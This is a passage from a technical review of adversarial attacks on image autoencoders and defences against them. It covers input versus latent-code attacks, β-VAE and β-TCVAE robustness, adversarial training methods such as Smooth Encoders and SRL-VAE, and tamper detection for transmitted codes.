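The effect of a small input attack depends on the product of the encoder and decoder Jacobians, whereas the effect of a small latent attack depends on J_dec alone. If an encoder has a slope of 2 and a decoder has a slope of 5, an input change of 0.1 moves the code by 0.2 and the output by 1. If the encoder's slope is halved and the decoder's is doubled, the same input change moves the code by 0.1 but still moves the output by 1, so the model is exactly as robust to input attacks as before. But a latent attack of 0.2 now moves the output by 2 instead of 1, which makes the squared error four times as large.

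If the encoder's slope halves everywhere, the codes are half as far apart, and measuring the attack budget in units of code spread removes this difference but not local ones. Suppose images vary only in brightness, evenly between 0 and 1, and the code has one entry. In model A the code equals the brightness. In model B the encoder has a slope of 0.5 up to a brightness of 0.8 and a slope of 3 above it, and the decoder exactly reverses this. Both models reconstruct perfectly and respond identically to input attacks, but for the darker 80% of images, B's decoder is twice as steep as A's. Even with the budget in units of code spread (0.289 for A and 0.238 for B), a small latent attack does 65% more damage to those images in B. A regulariser that forced the codes to match the prior's shape exactly would rule out this one-dimensional example, but real codes have many entries and match the prior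 only loosely.

For good reconstruction, the output has to follow the input in the directions in which real images vary. The product of the encoder's and decoder's slopes must therefore be close to 1 in those directions, so a flatter encoder needs a steeper decoder. But the encoder can ignore fine pixel noise without the decoder having to be any steeper. Whether a defence against input attacks improves, reduces or doesn't affect latent robustness therefore depends on the input directions in which it flattens the encoder.

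Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, found that how far an attack moves the code does not always match how much it damages the decoded picture. They attacked β-VAEs for FashionMNIST with 500 combinations of original and target, searching for a limited change to the original that would bring its posterior close to the target's. Although the attacked image's posterior stayed closer to the original's as β rose, which suggests greater robustness, the decoded pictures still resembled the target more than the original.

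Some of that apparent robustness comes from the measure, a symmetric KL divergence between posteriors. For two posteriors with means 1 apart, the divergence is 50 when σ is 0.1 and only 2 when σ is 0.5. A larger β widens the posteriors, so the divergence can fall even when the means move just as far.

Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, attacked programs that detect generated pictures. A latent diffusion model makes pictures with its autoencoder's decoder, and the autoencoder usually reconstructs them more accurately than it reconstructs real photographs. The detectors therefore flag a picture as generated if its reconstruction error is low. To evade them, an attacker adds faint noise to the picture that raises this error. One version of the attack pushes the picture's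 latent code away from its original value, and the other directly increases the LPIPS distance between the picture and its reconstruction.

Demchenko and colleagues tested three detectors on 300 generated pictures and 100 real photographs. They measured the chance that a detector ranks a random generated picture as more suspicious than a random photograph, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the noise could change each pixel by at most 3 or 4 of the 255 brightness levels, that chance generally fell to 0.5 or below. Noise computed for one generator's autoencoder also worked against others.

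The attack on the reconstruction was stronger than the attack on the code. Part of its advantage came from using LPIPS, the same measure the detectors use, since it weakened when it used squared error instead. It was also easier to see. In one comparison at 3 levels, the LPIPS distance between the clean and attacked pictures was 0.38, compared with 0.24 for the attack on the code. Pushing a code far away doesn't ensure that it decodes badly, whereas a targeted code-matching attack aims for a code that the decoder is known to handle well. That may be why attacking the code worked so well for Kos and colleagues on SVHN and less well here.

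These detectors compute the code themselves from the suspect picture, so an attacker has no transmitted code to alter. The relevant property is therefore robustness to altered inputs, and a steep decoder matters only through its contribution to the product.

### Who measured the VAE's advantage?

Papers often repeat that VAEs resist input attacks better than deterministic autoencoders, but measurements of this are hard to find. Lu and Chen cite two papers for the claim, but Schott and colleagues (2019) present a robust classifier for MNIST, and Willetts and colleagues compare VAEs with other VAEs. Camuto makes the claim without a source or a figure in *The Adversarial Robustness of VAEs*, a summary of work on the theory of robustness margins. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024) repeat it in *Adversarial Robustness of Variational Autoencoders across Intersectional Subgroups*, but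 they train only VAEs.

A 2016 paper by Tabacof, Tavares and Valle is the most likely place to find a direct comparison. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues report that it attacked ordinary and variational autoencoders on MNIST and SVHN and judged success by inspecting graphs, but they don't say which type was more robust.

Khan and Storkey also conclude that the probabilistic model is more robust, but they infer this from the effect of β. A β-VAE with β = 0.01 has little sampling noise, so it resembles a deterministic autoencoder. But almost nothing limits how widely its codes spread, and a wider spread makes the encoder steeper and the eigenvalues larger. A DAE with a regulariser on its codes wouldn't have this problem. Their formula doesn't imply that the VAE is more robust either, because the term J_σᵀJ_σ can only add to G. If two encoders have the same slopes for μ, the one that also outputs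 a varying σ is at least as sensitive.

Camuto's theory leads to a similar result. It turns the margin mentioned earlier, for shifts in the code, into one for changes to the input, within which the output will probably move by no more than r. Leaving out small correction terms, this input margin satisfies

margin ≥ σ_min Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J_μ‖

Here σ_min is the smallest posterior standard deviation, ‖J_μ‖ is the overall size of the encoder's slopes, and p is the probability that sampling noise alone keeps the output within r of its noiseless value. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution. More noise increases σ_min, which is in the numerator, but it also lowers p.

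If the encoder and decoder slopes stay the same, noise only reduces the guaranteed margin. For a code with one entry, an encoder slope of 2, a decoder slope of 5 and r = 1, the margin is 0.048 at σ = 0.2, 0.085 at σ = 0.1 and 0.0998 at σ = 0.01. As σ goes to 0, the margin approaches 0.1, the input change that moves a deterministic model's output by 1.

A VAE can still be more robust than a DAE if training with noise makes its slopes smaller. Camuto reports that β-VAEs have smaller encoder slopes and more noise than ordinary VAEs, and resist input attacks better. This is good evidence that stronger regularisation helps, at least up to a point. On CelebA, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues found less damage at β = 5 than at β = 1 or 10. But comparing VAEs with each other can't show that a matched DAE, with the same regulariser on its codes, would be less robust.

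### Disentanglement and input attacks

In a disentangled code, separate entries control separate features of the picture. One might rotate a chair, for instance, while another changes its size. The β-TCVAE encourages this by penalising the total correlation,

TC = KL[q(z) ‖ q(z₁) q(z₂) … q(z_d)]

Total correlation measures how much the aggregated posterior differs from what it would be if the entries of the latent code varied independently, and it is zero when they do. The β-TCVAE multiplies this part of the VAE's loss by β, so β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE.

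Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, ran code-matching input attacks on β-TCVAEs trained on dSprites (simple shapes), chairs and 3D faces. They attacked 20 images for each code size from 4 to 128 entries, with 50 penalties on the change to the input. On all three datasets, the attacker's final loss, which is higher when the attack fails, was much larger for β above 1 than for the ordinary VAE. In many cases the loss began to fall again when β became too large.

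They also built the Seatbelt-VAE, which stacks several layers of codes, feeds all of them to the decoder and penalises the total correlation of the top layer. At the largest settings of β on chairs and faces, the attacker's loss grew by a factor of about 10⁷, but the negative log-likelihood of the target picture only doubled. The negative log-likelihood is a better guide to what a receiver would see, because it depends on the decoder's output.

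Classifiers trained on the codes or on the reconstructed pictures give a more tangible result. The table shows their accuracy before and after a code-matching attack, using the convolutional classifier for pictures.

| Data and what the classifier reads | VAE | β-TCVAE | Seatbelt-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, code | 72% → 15% | 69% → 46% | 78% → 57% |
| SVHN, picture | 67% → 13% | 64% → 36% | 67% → 41% |
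| CIFAR-10, code | 57% → 16% | 49% → 26% | 48% → 39% |
| CIFAR-10, picture | 44% → 7% | 42% → 32% | 41% → 34% |

Making a VAE deeper without the penalty seems to help little. Kuzina and colleagues attacked NVAE, a deep hierarchical VAE for faces, by altering inputs to match a target's codes in the top layers only. When they matched the top two layers, the altered input was almost identical to the original (a structural similarity of 0.97 out of 1), but its reconstruction was much closer to the target's reconstruction (0.65) than to the original's (0.25).

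A high β makes reconstructions worse, and if a model can't reconstruct the target well, it is hard to make it output the target. To check whether this explained the gain in robustness, Willetts and colleagues measured how far the target was from the model's own reconstruction of it and from the attacked output as β rose. Under code-matching attacks, the distance to the attacked output grew faster, so poor reconstruction doesn't account for all of the gain. The difference was much less clear under output-matching attacks. The control is partial because they didn't match the models for reconstruction quality before attacking them.

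The models' disentanglement scores had no simple relation to the attacker's loss, so they don't credit disentanglement itself either. They argue that the penalty widens the posteriors until they overlap, which forces similar codes to represent similar images. If that is right, the decoder should become smoother too, and latent robustness should improve along with input robustness.

### The same penalty under a latent attack

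In 2023, Lu and Chen found the reverse when they trained β-TCVAEs on MNIST and attacked the codes directly, with an all-black target. They scored robustness by AADDC (larger is more robust), with limits of 0.06 for LPIPS and 0.75 for SSIM.

| β | LPIPS score | SSIM score | FID score (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0209 | 0.0843 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 0.0208 | 0.0848 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.0203 | 0.0833 | 1.04 |
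| 30 | 0.0196 | 0.0813 | 1.17 |
| 50 | 0.0179 | 0.0744 | 1.23 |

From β = 1 to β = 50, the LPIPS score falls by 14% and the SSIM score by 12%, although the SSIM score rises slightly at β = 5. The FID score falls to its lowest value at β = 10, then regains most of what it lost. Average damage rose by about 8% measured by LPIPS and about 6% measured by 1 − SSIM, if the budgets ran from 0 to 1 and the curves did not touch the lines.

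The LPIPS scores fall steadily, which is some evidence of a real trend, since five unrelated scores would do so only once in 120 times. The size of the effect is much less certain. The scores fall by 0.003 in total, while Lu and Chen's two scores for an MMD-VAE on the same dataset differed by 0.026. They also report no repeated training runs for the β-TCVAEs.

Lu and Chen also describe no control for reconstruction quality, even though they expect it to worsen as β rises. This could bias the result either way. A blurry decoder usually has gentler slopes, which would hide a loss of robustness. But a heavily penalised model may keep its information in fewer code entries, and the decoder then has to respond more strongly to each one. Lu and Chen don't report how many entries remained in use or how widely the codes were spread. They conclude that disentangling damages latent robustness, but they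 report no measure of disentanglement, so their conclusion applies only to raising β.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Willetts and colleagues mostly stop at β = 10 in the image experiments for which they list values. Over that range, Lu and Chen's LPIPS score falls by only 2.5% and their SSIM score by 1.2%, so latent robustness barely changes where the gains against input attacks appear. This is consistent with the chain rule if the penalty mainly flattens the encoder. If the decoder had to become steeper to compensate at β = 30 or 50, that would explain the rest of Lu and Chen's trend, but they measured neither the encoder's slope nor the decoder's.

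The two teams may not have tested the same penalty. Willetts and colleagues note that estimating total correlation requires large batches, and that with small batches a β-TCVAE behaves much like a β-VAE. They trained with 1,024 images per batch, while Lu and Chen give a batch size of 64 for their models. Running both an input attack and a latent attack on the same β-TCVAEs, trained with large batches from several random starts, would show whether the penalty increases one kind of robustness while reducing the other.

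## How much does adversarial training help?

In adversarial training, the trainer attacks a network during training and updates it to give the right output anyway. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the defence that has worked best in experiments across deep learning. With an autoencoder, the trainer can attack either the images, as most published methods do, or the codes. Training on attacked images mostly changes the encoder, which has to keep the code nearly the same when a few pixels change. Training on attacked codes changes the decoder, the only part of the network that a latent attack affects.

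### Training the decoder on attacked codes

In 2023, Lu and Chen tried latent adversarial training on a VAE. Their training program does the following with each batch of images:

1. Encode and decode the images, and update the encoder and decoder together with the ordinary loss.
2. Draw a fresh code for each image from its posterior.
3. Run an untargeted PGD attack on these codes, which makes the decoded pictures as unlike the original reconstructions as possible. SSIM measures the difference.
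4. Update the decoder alone, so that the attacked codes decode to the original images. Squared error measures the difference here.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times before taking the next batch.

Apart from the switch between SSIM and squared error, steps 3 and 4 look for the decoder that minimises

average over images of max ‖x − dec(z + δ)‖², where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The fresh draw in step 2 moves the search away from the original code, where an untargeted attack has no gradient to follow. Step 4 does not train the encoder on this loss, because the encoder could then reduce the damage by moving the codes further apart without making the decoder any smoother.

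Training on attacked codes could flatten a decoder's steep directions without losing as much fine detail as training on random noise would. The earlier linear decoder has a sensitivity of 5 in one direction and 0.2 in each of the other 127. A worst-case change of length 0.5 causes a squared error of 6.25, while a random change of the same length causes 0.0587 on average. The attack therefore produces about 100 times as much pressure to flatten the steep direction. To cause the same error, random noise would need a standard deviation of 0.46 in every entry, which is nearly half the spread of a standard Gaussian code and would obscure much of the fine detail.

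Lu and Chen trained their VAE on attacks with a budget of 0.05, then compared it with an ordinary VAE under a targeted attack. By LPIPS, the adversarially trained VAE was more robust at every budget shown. By SSIM, it did better at small budgets but worse at larger ones. Lu and Chen present these results as curves, without AADDC scores.

The two measures may disagree because the test attack also used SSIM to measure similarity. It optimised something close to the SSIM score and affected LPIPS only indirectly, so the SSIM curve is probably the more demanding test. The protection at small budgets extended to a somewhat different attack from the one used in training, since only the test attack had a target.

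### Why protection may end near the training budget

According to Lu and Chen, the decoder had no defence against much larger attacks because it was trained only on attacks of size 0.05. If they tested the same attack sizes as in their other MNIST experiments, the largest was 20 times the size used in training.

A one-dimensional example shows how adversarial training could make a decoder worse than an ordinary one. Suppose two codes lie 1 apart, their pictures differ by 10 units, and the ordinary decoder's output changes evenly between them. Training at a budget of 0.05 makes the output constant within 0.05 of each code, so the whole change must happen in the remaining 0.9, and the slope there rises from 10 to 11.1. Training at 0.4 leaves only 0.2 for the change and raises the slope to 50. The table shows how far an attacker who starts at one code can move the output.

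| Change in the code | Ordinary decoder | Trained at 0.05 | Trained at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 8.3 | 10 |

Adversarial training with a budget of 0.05 helps a great deal against changes of 0.05, hardly helps against changes of 0.3, and does slight harm beyond the midpoint between the codes. This matches the crossing of the SSIM curves, but Lu and Chen did not measure the decoder's slopes, so other explanations remain possible. A larger training budget protects a larger region, but only up to half the distance between neighbouring codes. Beyond that, some codes would have to decode to two different pictures, and a decoder trained on squared error would tend to produce a blurred average.

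A budget of 0.05 is also small compared with the noise that a VAE's decoder may already receive. If σ is 0.1 for an entry of the latent code, ordinary sampling moves that entry by more than 0.05 in 62% of draws. The attack then adds much less than we would expect from its budget, except in the most sensitive entries, where σ tends to be smaller.

The training attack may have been weak as well. If Lu and Chen kept their default PGD step of 1, which was already too large for most of their tests, the step was 20 times the training budget. A better search might have found more damaging codes to train on. They also didn't train a third VAE on random changes of length 0.05, so the improvement may have come from the extra decoder training rather than from the search for damaging codes.

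Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training, which needs one forward and backward pass per batch. With ten PGD steps, each adversarial update takes ten forward and backward passes through the decoder to find the adversarial codes and one more to train on them.

### A deterministic autoencoder trained on attacked images

Saseendran and colleagues combined adversarial training with a deterministic autoencoder in 2022, but their attacks change the input, both in training and in testing. Their model's prior is a mixture of several Gaussians (ten for MNIST) instead of the usual single one. They expect similar images to fall in the same component and dissimilar ones to be far apart, which should make it harder for a small change in an image to move its code to the wrong place.

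The regulariser is based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which compares two distributions through their cumulative curves. A cumulative curve gives the share of the sample that lies below each value. For each entry of the code, the loss takes the squared difference between the batch's curve and the prior's. Because this treats every entry separately, another term compares the codes' covariances with those of the prior.

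For each training image x, the attack looks for a change δ to the pixels that moves the code as far as possible:

maximise ‖enc(x + δ) − enc(x)‖², where no pixel changes by more than ε

It takes a single gradient step, which is much cheaper than PGD. Saseendran and colleagues then compare two ways of using the attacked images. In the version they call "augmented", the codes of clean and attacked images must each follow the prior. In their full method, which also ties the attacked codes to the clean ones, the loss has two further requirements:

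- The cumulative curves of the clean and the attacked codes must agree with each other.
- The covariance between clean and attacked codes must equal α times the prior's covariance, where α is 0.95 for MNIST and FashionMNIST and 0.92 for SVHN and CelebA.

The covariance requirement is what keeps each attacked code near its own original, because two sets of codes can have identical cumulative curves even if every attacked code has swapped places with another image's code. If an entry has variance 1 and its clean and attacked values have correlation α, their mean squared distance is 2(1 − α). For α = 0.95 this is 0.1, a typical distance of 0.32. For α = 0 it is 2, a typical distance of 1.41, which is as far apart as the codes of two unrelated images.

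The reconstruction loss uses only the clean codes with Gaussian noise added, so the decoder is never trained to reconstruct an image from an attacked code. The adversarial terms depend only on the encoder. Lu and Chen's method does the opposite in this respect.

### Separating the ingredients

Saseendran and colleagues tested each model on 100 images in ten trials, limiting the Euclidean length of the change to the pixels to 1, 3 or 5. The maximum-damage attack is designed to move the decoded picture as far as possible from the clean reconstruction. They measured how much of the picture remained with MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that compares images at several scales. Under this attack, a higher score means a more robust model. The table shows the MNIST results, including some from the paper's supplement.

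| Model | Limit 1 | Limit 3 | Limit 5 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 43.2 |
| Smooth Encoders (adversarially trained VAE) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 47.3 |
| DAE, mixture prior, no adversarial training | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 38.9 |
| DAE, mixture prior, attacked samples added | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 40.2 |
| DAE, mixture prior, attacked codes tied to clean ones | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 39.4 |
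| DAE, single Gaussian prior, attacked codes tied to clean ones | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 41.4 |

At the largest limit, similarity is 0.08 for the VAE and 0.30 for the DAE without adversarial training. Adversarial training raises the DAE's similarity to 0.54 with attacked samples and 0.69 with the tie. Switching from the VAE to the DAE therefore accounts for 0.22 of the total gain of 0.61, and adversarial training accounts for the other 0.39.

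The two models differ in their priors, their regularisers and the amount of noise they receive during training, as well as in their encoders, so the 0.22 difference doesn't measure the benefit of a deterministic encoder alone. Separating these effects would require a DAE with a single Gaussian prior and no adversarial training, which Saseendran and colleagues don't report. With adversarial training, replacing the single Gaussian prior with a mixture raises the DAE's score by only 0.07, and increasing the number of components from 10 to 25 adds another 0.02.

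Clean reconstruction quality can't explain differences this large. On unattacked MNIST images, the VAE's reconstructions score 0.94 and the full method's 0.97.

The improvement from 0.54 to 0.69 probably overstates the benefit of tying attacked codes to clean ones. Saseendran and colleagues write that the augmented version ignores the covariance between clean and attacked codes, but their formula gives that covariance a target of zero. That target penalises attacked codes for staying close to their originals, the opposite of what a defence needs. A version with no covariance target might have scored above 0.54.

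The supplement also shows that the covariance target is the effective part of the tie, while comparing the cumulative curves seems to add little. At α = 0.1, the loss still compares the curves, but similarity at the largest limit is 0.50, slightly below that of the augmented version. Similarity rises to 0.63 at α = 0.5 and 0.69 at α = 0.95. Raising α to 1 brings no further gain and increases the FID from 39.4 to 41.9.

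### An adversarially trained VAE as the comparison

Smooth Encoders, a 2020 method by Cemgil and colleagues, trains a VAE's encoder on images attacked with PGD and reduces a Wasserstein distance between the codes of clean and attacked images. In tests by Saseendran and colleagues, it raised the VAE's score at the largest limit from 0.08 to 0.54. This gain of 0.46 is larger than the DAE's gain of 0.39 from adversarial training, although the VAE had more room to improve.

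The fairest comparison between the two kinds of model is Smooth Encoders against the DAE with a single Gaussian prior. Under the maximum-damage attack, they score 0.90 and 0.89 respectively at a limit of 1, and 0.54 and 0.62 at a limit of 5. Under a code-matching attack, where a lower similarity to the attacker's target is better, they score 0.68 and 0.70 at the largest limit. The deterministic model therefore has an advantage against the maximum-damage attack at larger limits, but none against the code-matching attack. The two methods differ in their attacks and losses as well as their encoders. Saseendran and colleagues also had to write their own version of Smooth Encoders, which may not perform as well as the original.

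The full method also did best on the other datasets, though it beat Smooth Encoders only slightly on CelebA. The table shows similarity after the maximum-damage attack at the largest limit.

| Dataset | VAE | Smooth Encoders | Full method | FID, VAE | FID, Smooth Encoders | FID, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 43.2 | 47.3 | 39.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 70.2 | 72.3 | 64.9 |
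| SVHN | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 59.0 | 61.3 | 38.9 |
| CelebA | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 69.5 | 72.7 | 52.0 |

The method in Smooth Encoders made the generated images slightly worse on every dataset, while Saseendran and colleagues' full method had a better FID than the plain VAE. Most of that improvement comes from the underlying DAE. On MNIST, its FID was 38.9 before adversarial training and 39.4 after, a difference smaller than the variation of 0.9 they report between runs. They can fairly say that robustness didn't reduce image quality on MNIST, but not that it improved the images.

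When Saseendran and colleagues trained with PGD instead of the one-step attack, training took twice as long and the score at the largest limit rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. In classifiers, training on one-step attacks sometimes produces models that resist only such attacks. The small difference here is mildly reassuring, but they don't report how many steps or restarts their test attacks used, so a stronger attack might lower all the scores.

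A further experiment, which does not involve the decoder, confirms that the encoder improved. Classifiers were trained to predict the digit or clothing type from the code, then tested under the code-matching attack with a limit of 1. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 92% to 59% for the VAE, from 94% to 69% for Smooth Encoders and from 96% to 92% for the full method. Such an encoder would not protect against an attacker who edits the code directly, and neither Smooth Encoders nor the full method has reported results against this kind of attack.

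### Retraining the encoder of Stable Diffusion's VAE

*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applied adversarial training to a much larger model. Its method, SRL-VAE, updates only the encoder of Stable Diffusion's already trained VAE, so existing image generators can keep using the same decoder. The paper presents SRL-VAE as the first adversarial training method made for VAEs, but Smooth Encoders came earlier.

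The attack changes each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels and takes ten PGD steps to make the reconstruction as bad as possible, measured by squared error and LPIPS. The encoder then learns to give the attacked image a code that decodes to the original. An "originality loss" keeps the codes of clean images close to those of the old encoder:

‖μ − μ_old‖² + ‖ln σ² − ln σ_old²‖²

Fine-tuning used 100,000 images at 256 by 256 pixels and took about seven hours on four graphics cards. The table compares reconstructions of clean images before and after fine-tuning. The last column gives the FID between originals and reconstructions.

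| Dataset and encoder | PSNR (decibels) | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 23.68 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 8.79 |
| COCO, SRL-VAE | 24.46 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 7.92 |
| ImageNet, original | 23.53 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 3.71 |
| ImageNet, SRL-VAE | 24.48 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 3.09 |

Three of the four fidelity measures improved on both datasets, and LPIPS became slightly worse. Lee and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can improve fidelity and robustness together. But the attacks may not have caused the better fidelity, because any further training on reconstruction error might raise the peak signal-to-noise ratio. The study has no comparison encoder fine-tuned on the same images without attacks.

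The SRL-VAE ablation gives some reason to doubt the benefit of adversarial training. Without the originality loss, the peak signal-to-noise ratio on COCO rose further, to 26.55 decibels, but LPIPS worsened to 0.23 and FID to 15.46, so a higher pixel score came with less realistic pictures. Image generators trained on the original VAE and on SRL-VAE had FIDs of 91.54 and 91.27. Both generators were still poor after only ten epochs, so the near tie is weak evidence of how fully trained ones would compare.

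The robustness results are stronger. PhotoGuard, MIST and Glaze add faint noise to a picture so that image generators can't edit it or copy its style. Lee and colleagues treated these tools as input attacks and used FID to compare edits of 100 protected pictures with edits of the unprotected originals. A lower FID means the protection had less effect.

| Protection | FID, original VAE | FID, SRL-VAE |
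|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 221.1 | 68.4 |
| MIST | 146.1 | 60.5 |
| Glaze | 86.4 | 57.3 |

PhotoGuard's noise could change each pixel by up to 16 levels, twice the limit used in training, so the encoder's protection extended somewhat beyond the attacks it was trained on. The same robustness makes these tools less effective for the artists who rely on them. Lee and colleagues also found that the retrained encoder largely blocked Nightshade, which poisons a generator's training images so that, for example, a request for a cake produces a car.

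The retraining leaves the system just as vulnerable to a latent attack, in which someone alters a code on its way to the decoder. Because the decoder is frozen, any given code decodes to the same picture as before, and the decoder Jacobian at that code is also the same. The "smooth" latent space in the title is one where the code moves little when the image changes. Lee and colleagues demonstrate this by disturbing images and measuring the distance between codes.

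### Decoders trained on disturbed codes

Since 2025, developers of image generators have also been training decoders on perturbed latent codes. They do this to make the decoder tolerate a generator's slight errors, not for security.

*Robust Latent Matters* uses codes made up of entries from a fixed set. During training, it disturbs an image's code by replacing randomly chosen entries, each with one of its nearest neighbours in the set. *Image Tokenizer Needs Post-Training* (2025) also trains with artificial disturbances, then adds a stage in which the decoder adapts to a finished generator. The errors in that second stage are closer to those the decoder will meet in use, but unlike an attacker's disturbances, they are not designed to do harm.

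*Latent Denoising Makes Good Tokenizers* trains on codes blended with heavy noise. The FID of the generated images improved from 3.31 to 2.77 with one type of generator and from 6.97 to 5.56 with another. Drawing strong noise more often lowered them further, to 2.58 and 5.44. These scores measure how well a generator works with the codes and only indirectly how well the decoder tolerates changes to them.

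Representation autoencoders use a pretrained image-recognition network as the encoder and a newly trained decoder. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* added noise of random strength to the codes used to train the decoder. This improved the FID of generated images from 4.81 to 4.28, but worsened the FID of reconstructions from exact codes, from 0.49 to 0.57.

*Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* compared two ways of choosing the noise level, which is relevant to Lu and Chen's method. One decoder was trained with the noise level fixed at 0.1, and another with a level drawn at random between 0 and 0.2. The table shows the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels.

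| Decoder | Clean code | Noise of 0.1 | Noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.32 | 17.72 | 13.68 |
| Always trained with 0.1 | 25.45 | 23.56 | 19.98 |
| Trained with 0 to 0.2 | 30.91 | 23.78 | 21.61 |

Training at a single noise level reduced quality on clean codes by 6.9 decibels, compared with 1.4 for mixed levels, and gave no advantage even at the level used in training. If attacks behave like noise in this respect, Lu and Chen would have had better results drawing the training budget at random between 0 and some value above 0.05, instead of fixing it at 0.05. No one seems to have tried this.

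None of these five projects appears to have tested its decoder against a deliberate search for the worst change. Their evidence comes from random noise, random replacements and generator errors.

### Noise-trained decoders under a worst-case attack

Research on semantic communication provides the missing kind of test, because Zhang and colleagues ran gradient attacks on noise-trained DeepJSCC decoders. They also derived a lower limit on the power the attacker needs:

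power ≥ (√D* − √D₀)² / G²

D* is the squared error the attacker wants to cause, D₀ is the error that channel noise causes anyway, and G is an upper limit on the decoder's slope. If D₀ is 1, D* is 9 and G is 5, the attacker needs a power of at least 0.16. This minimum is proportional to 1/G², so halving G raises it to 0.64. Any training that flattens the decoder everywhere therefore makes the attack harder. But G has to hold for the whole latent space, so a single steep region weakens the guarantee for every code.

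Disrupting DeepJSCC took up to 14 to 16 times as much attack power as disrupting a conventional system. A decoder trained with random noise but no deliberate attacks can therefore withstand such attacks better than an established alternative. The comparison doesn't show how much of that resistance comes from the noise, because it didn't include the same decoder trained without noise.

Fallahreyhani, Azmi and colleagues (2026), in *TwinViT-DeepJSCC*, tested a DeepJSCC system with added defences against attacks on both the image and the transmitted signal. The system sends small colour photographs from CIFAR-100 over a simulated radio link. Against attacks on the signal, it improved the peak signal-to-noise ratio by up to 10.8 decibels, which cuts the squared error to about a twelfth. Against attacks on the image, the improvement was at most 9.5 decibels. Fallahreyhani and colleagues attribute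 these gains to masking the sensitive parts of the code before transmission and cleaning up the received signal, so the results don't show how much training on attacked codes helps.

### Where each method acts

| Method | Changed during training | Part trained to cope | Cost | Tested against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training | codes, by PGD | decoder of a VAE | about 11 decoder passes per extra update | latent attacks |
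| Smooth Encoders | images, by PGD | encoder of a VAE | about twice the time of the one-step method, slightly worse FID | input attacks |
| Mixture-prior DAE with tied codes | images, in one step | encoder of a DAE | one attack step per image, and α to tune | input attacks |
| SRL-VAE | images, by PGD | encoder of a finished VAE | about 28 hours on one graphics card, slightly worse LPIPS | input attacks |
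| Noise-trained representation autoencoder | codes, at random | decoder | little extra computing, some loss of detail | random noise and generator errors |

*End-to-End Learned Image Coding* describes a similar trade-off for image codecs. Adversarial training adapts a codec well to the kind of disturbance it was trained on, but it makes training more computationally demanding and may worsen the compression of clean images. This assessment also concerns input attacks.

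Encoder methods have the most convincing numbers, but they defend against an attacker who can only alter images. Lu and Chen's method is the only one in the table that trains an autoencoder on deliberately attacked codes, and its evidence is a single pair of curves for one VAE. Encoder and decoder methods would in principle be easy to combine, since each leaves the other half of the network free to change.

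No study appears to have applied latent adversarial training to matched VAEs and DAEs. Lu and Chen had both kinds of model but trained only a VAE in this way. Their procedure would need only one change for a DAE, a small random shift at the start of the attack, because a deterministic encoder always gives the same code for the same input.

The experiment could use one of Lu and Chen's pairs, such as the MMD-VAE and the MMD-DAE, and train each model in three ways: as before, with random changes to the codes, and with adversarial changes of the same length. A DAE's decoder receives no noise in ordinary training, so it should gain more from the extra training than a VAE's decoder with a σ of 0.1. If the two models then proved equally robust, the decoder's training would matter more than the type of encoder. If the DAE remained more robust, as they found without adversarial training, the cause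 would more likely be how its encoder arranges the codes.

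## What else protects a decoder from a tampered code?

Adversarial training is meant to make tampering less harmful, but a receiver can also reject a code that someone has changed. If the sender stores or transmits the code as bits, ordinary cryptography makes this possible for any model. The sender calculates a short tag from the code's bits and a secret key shared with the receiver, then attaches the tag to the code. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the code if the two tags differ. An attacker without the key has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of guessing a 128-bit tag. A digital signature works similarly but lets anyone check it with a public key, which suits an archive with many readers.

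A 128-bit tag takes up 16 bytes. It adds 3% to a CelebA code of 128 entries stored as 32-bit numbers, and 40% to a ten-entry MNIST code, although one tag can cover many codes. The tag should also cover a sequence number or file name, so that an attacker can't resend an old code with its valid tag.

Creswell and colleagues wrote in 2017 that researchers were "less able to design methods" for detecting tampered encodings than for producing encodings. This is too pessimistic for digital codes, where a tag can detect tampering, but a tag fails in other settings. In DeepJSCC, channel noise alters every transmitted number even without an attack, so a receiver that required an exact match would reject everything. A compromised sender has the key and can tag a damaging code. If someone alters the picture before encoding, as in the kitten scenario, an honest sender tags the resulting code and it passes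 the check.

### Looking for unusual codes

Without a valid tag, a receiver can check whether the code looks like one the encoder would produce. Creswell and colleagues assumed that each unaltered entry follows a standard Gaussian, so it lies between −2.807 and 2.807 with a probability of 99.5%. They calculated that if an attacker adds 1, 2 or 5 to an entry, it falls outside that range with a probability of 4%, 20% or 98%, respectively.

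Their codes have 200 entries, so on average one entry of an unaltered code falls outside the range by chance. A receiver that rejected every code with an outlier would reject 63% of unaltered codes. Lowering that rate to 1% requires widening the range to about ±4.06, which makes the check much weaker.

| Change to one entry | Probability of leaving ±2.807 | Probability of leaving ±4.06 |
|---|---|---|
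| none | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
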